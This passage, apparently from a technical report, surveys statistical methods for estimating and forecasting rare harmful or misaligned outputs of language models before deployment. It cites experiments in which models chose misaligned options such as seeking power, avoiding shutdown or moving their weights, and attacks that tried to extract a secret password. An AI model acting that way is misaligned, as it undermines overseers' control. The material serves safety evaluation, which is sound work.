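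This belief is hard to justify for AI models. Logs from earlier models are an obvious source of evidence, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence across a software change by assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to defend for rare failures of a new language model. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so its absence from GPT-5's logs would have given false confidence about the newer model. The same paper describes a more cautious approach, in which an operator starts with a limited deployment and expands it as failure-free experience accumulates.

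### Sampling where failures are likely

A developer can also learn more from the same amount of grading by choosing which prompts to test. In an invented example, a log contains 10 million prompts, and a classifier marks 1% of them as risky. A new model fails on one in 1,000 of the risky prompts and one in 10 million of the others, so its overall failure rate is about 10 per million prompts. The developer can grade 100,000 of its responses.

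A simple random sample would contain about one failure, with a standard error as large as the rate itself. A stratified sample might instead take 50,000 prompts from each group. It would contain about 50 failures on risky prompts and almost certainly none on the others. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

$$0.01 \times \frac{50}{50{,}000} + 0.99 \times \frac{0}{50{,}000} = 10 \text{ per million},$$

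with a standard error of about 1.4 per million.

This standard error is misleadingly small. By the rule of three, zero failures in 50,000 ordinary prompts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 60 per million in that group, six times the overall estimate. A simple random sample with one failure would give an overall upper limit of about 47 per million, so over-sampling the risky prompts has improved the estimate without lowering the upper limit.

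The stratified design is more likely than the simple random sample to miss a new kind of trigger. If an innocent-looking phrase causes failures and the classifier doesn't flag it, the prompts containing it fall into the ordinary group. The stratified design tests one in 198 of those prompts, compared with one in 100 for the simple random sample.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often. They drew $k$ responses $x_i$ to a prompt $c$ from the unsafe version $q$ and estimated the original model's probability of harm by

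$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as one-thousandth of a case.

On benchmarks for misuse and misalignment, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when directly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Ordinary paraphrases could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%.

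The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original model's failures, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each once in 10,000 responses. The unsafe version produces the first failure 10% of the time and the second once in a million responses. A thousand of its responses would contain about 100 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate would then be half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of about 10% of its value. If one failure of the second kind appeared, its weight of 100 would raise the estimate to about 10%, or 500 times the true rate.

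Reichherzer and colleagues propose another way to estimate the rate of failures that fine-tuning has made rare. They move the token probabilities back to those of the original model, and then further in the same direction, until failures are common enough to count. They then extrapolate the logarithm of the failure rate back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where failures took one form, but extrapolation avoided reweighting's largest errors on longer functions, where failures took several forms.

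*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which samples only from the original model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written responses whose internal activations suggest a coming failure. All three methods need access to the model's probabilities or activations, so an outsider with only a log can't use them.

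### Forecasting the most dangerous query

These methods measure the risk of prompts that someone has already chosen. A large deployment will also receive prompts unlike any in the test, and a few may be far more dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller sample of prompts to try to predict how dangerous the worst prompts in a deployment would be.

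A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. This can be one in a million for one query and one in a thousand for another, even if neither has ever produced the behaviour. A sample of queries therefore contains information about risk even when it includes no failures.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ approaches 1. Extreme-value theory says that the maximum of a large sample tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three types of distribution. They assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

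$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score corresponding to $Q(n)$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to larger $n$.

For example, suppose the fitted line passes through an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ for the top query in 100 and $10^{-6}$ for the top query in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries:

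| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Small errors in the slope can change the forecast a lot. The forecast for a million queries would be 0.08% if the exponent shrank by 20% each time, and 0.9% if it shrank by 30%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100,000 machine-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword in it, because the researchers could calculate this without repeated sampling.

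They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it two-option questions. One option in each was a misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its weights or important information elsewhere. For comparison, they made forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

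| Quantity forecast | Gumbel line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, harmful information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.1 |

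An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others must have been wrong by a factor of at least 100 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

The misalignment errors in the fourth row are small partly because some prompts in the sample already had high probabilities, which limits how large the error can be. On questions where no sampled prompt had a probability above 50%, the error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the bell curve.

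In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses repeatedly and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecast's error for the highest probability was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest value in the sample. When the highest probability was below 50% in the sample but above 50% in the simulated deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

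Some deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times larger than the sample. A deployment of a billion conversations is also a thousand times larger than a log of a million, but it can include much rarer behaviours than these experiments covered.

### When the worst queries are of a different kind

The forecast requires that the tail stays straight, the sample and the deployment draw queries from the same distribution, and the sample includes the kinds of query that turn out to be most dangerous. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 open models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a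 deployment of only 2,050 prompts.

They separate the forecast error by cause. When the line is fitted to ten points, random variation in the highest scores tends to make forecasts too high. This may help explain why most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were not too low. A curved tail can cause an error in either direction. If the sample is missing a dangerous kind of query, the forecast is too low.

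Suppose such queries make up a share $r$ of traffic. The chance that they are absent from a log of $m$ queries but present among $n$ later ones is

$$(1-r)^m\,\big[1-(1-r)^n\big].$$

If a kind of query arrives once in ten million, there is about a 90% chance that it will be missing from a log of a million queries but appear in a deployment of a billion. If it is missing, the ten highest scores in the log come from other kinds of query, and they could lie on a straight line without giving any information about the missing kind.

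A shift in traffic also makes the forecast worse. In one experiment, models had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment traffic from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

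Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its risks are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a larger simulated deployment, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the sample. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that barely changed the model cut it by a factor of 3.2. But they tested the trained models only on kinds of prompt also used in training, so the results do not show that the method would help with a trigger nobody has thought of.
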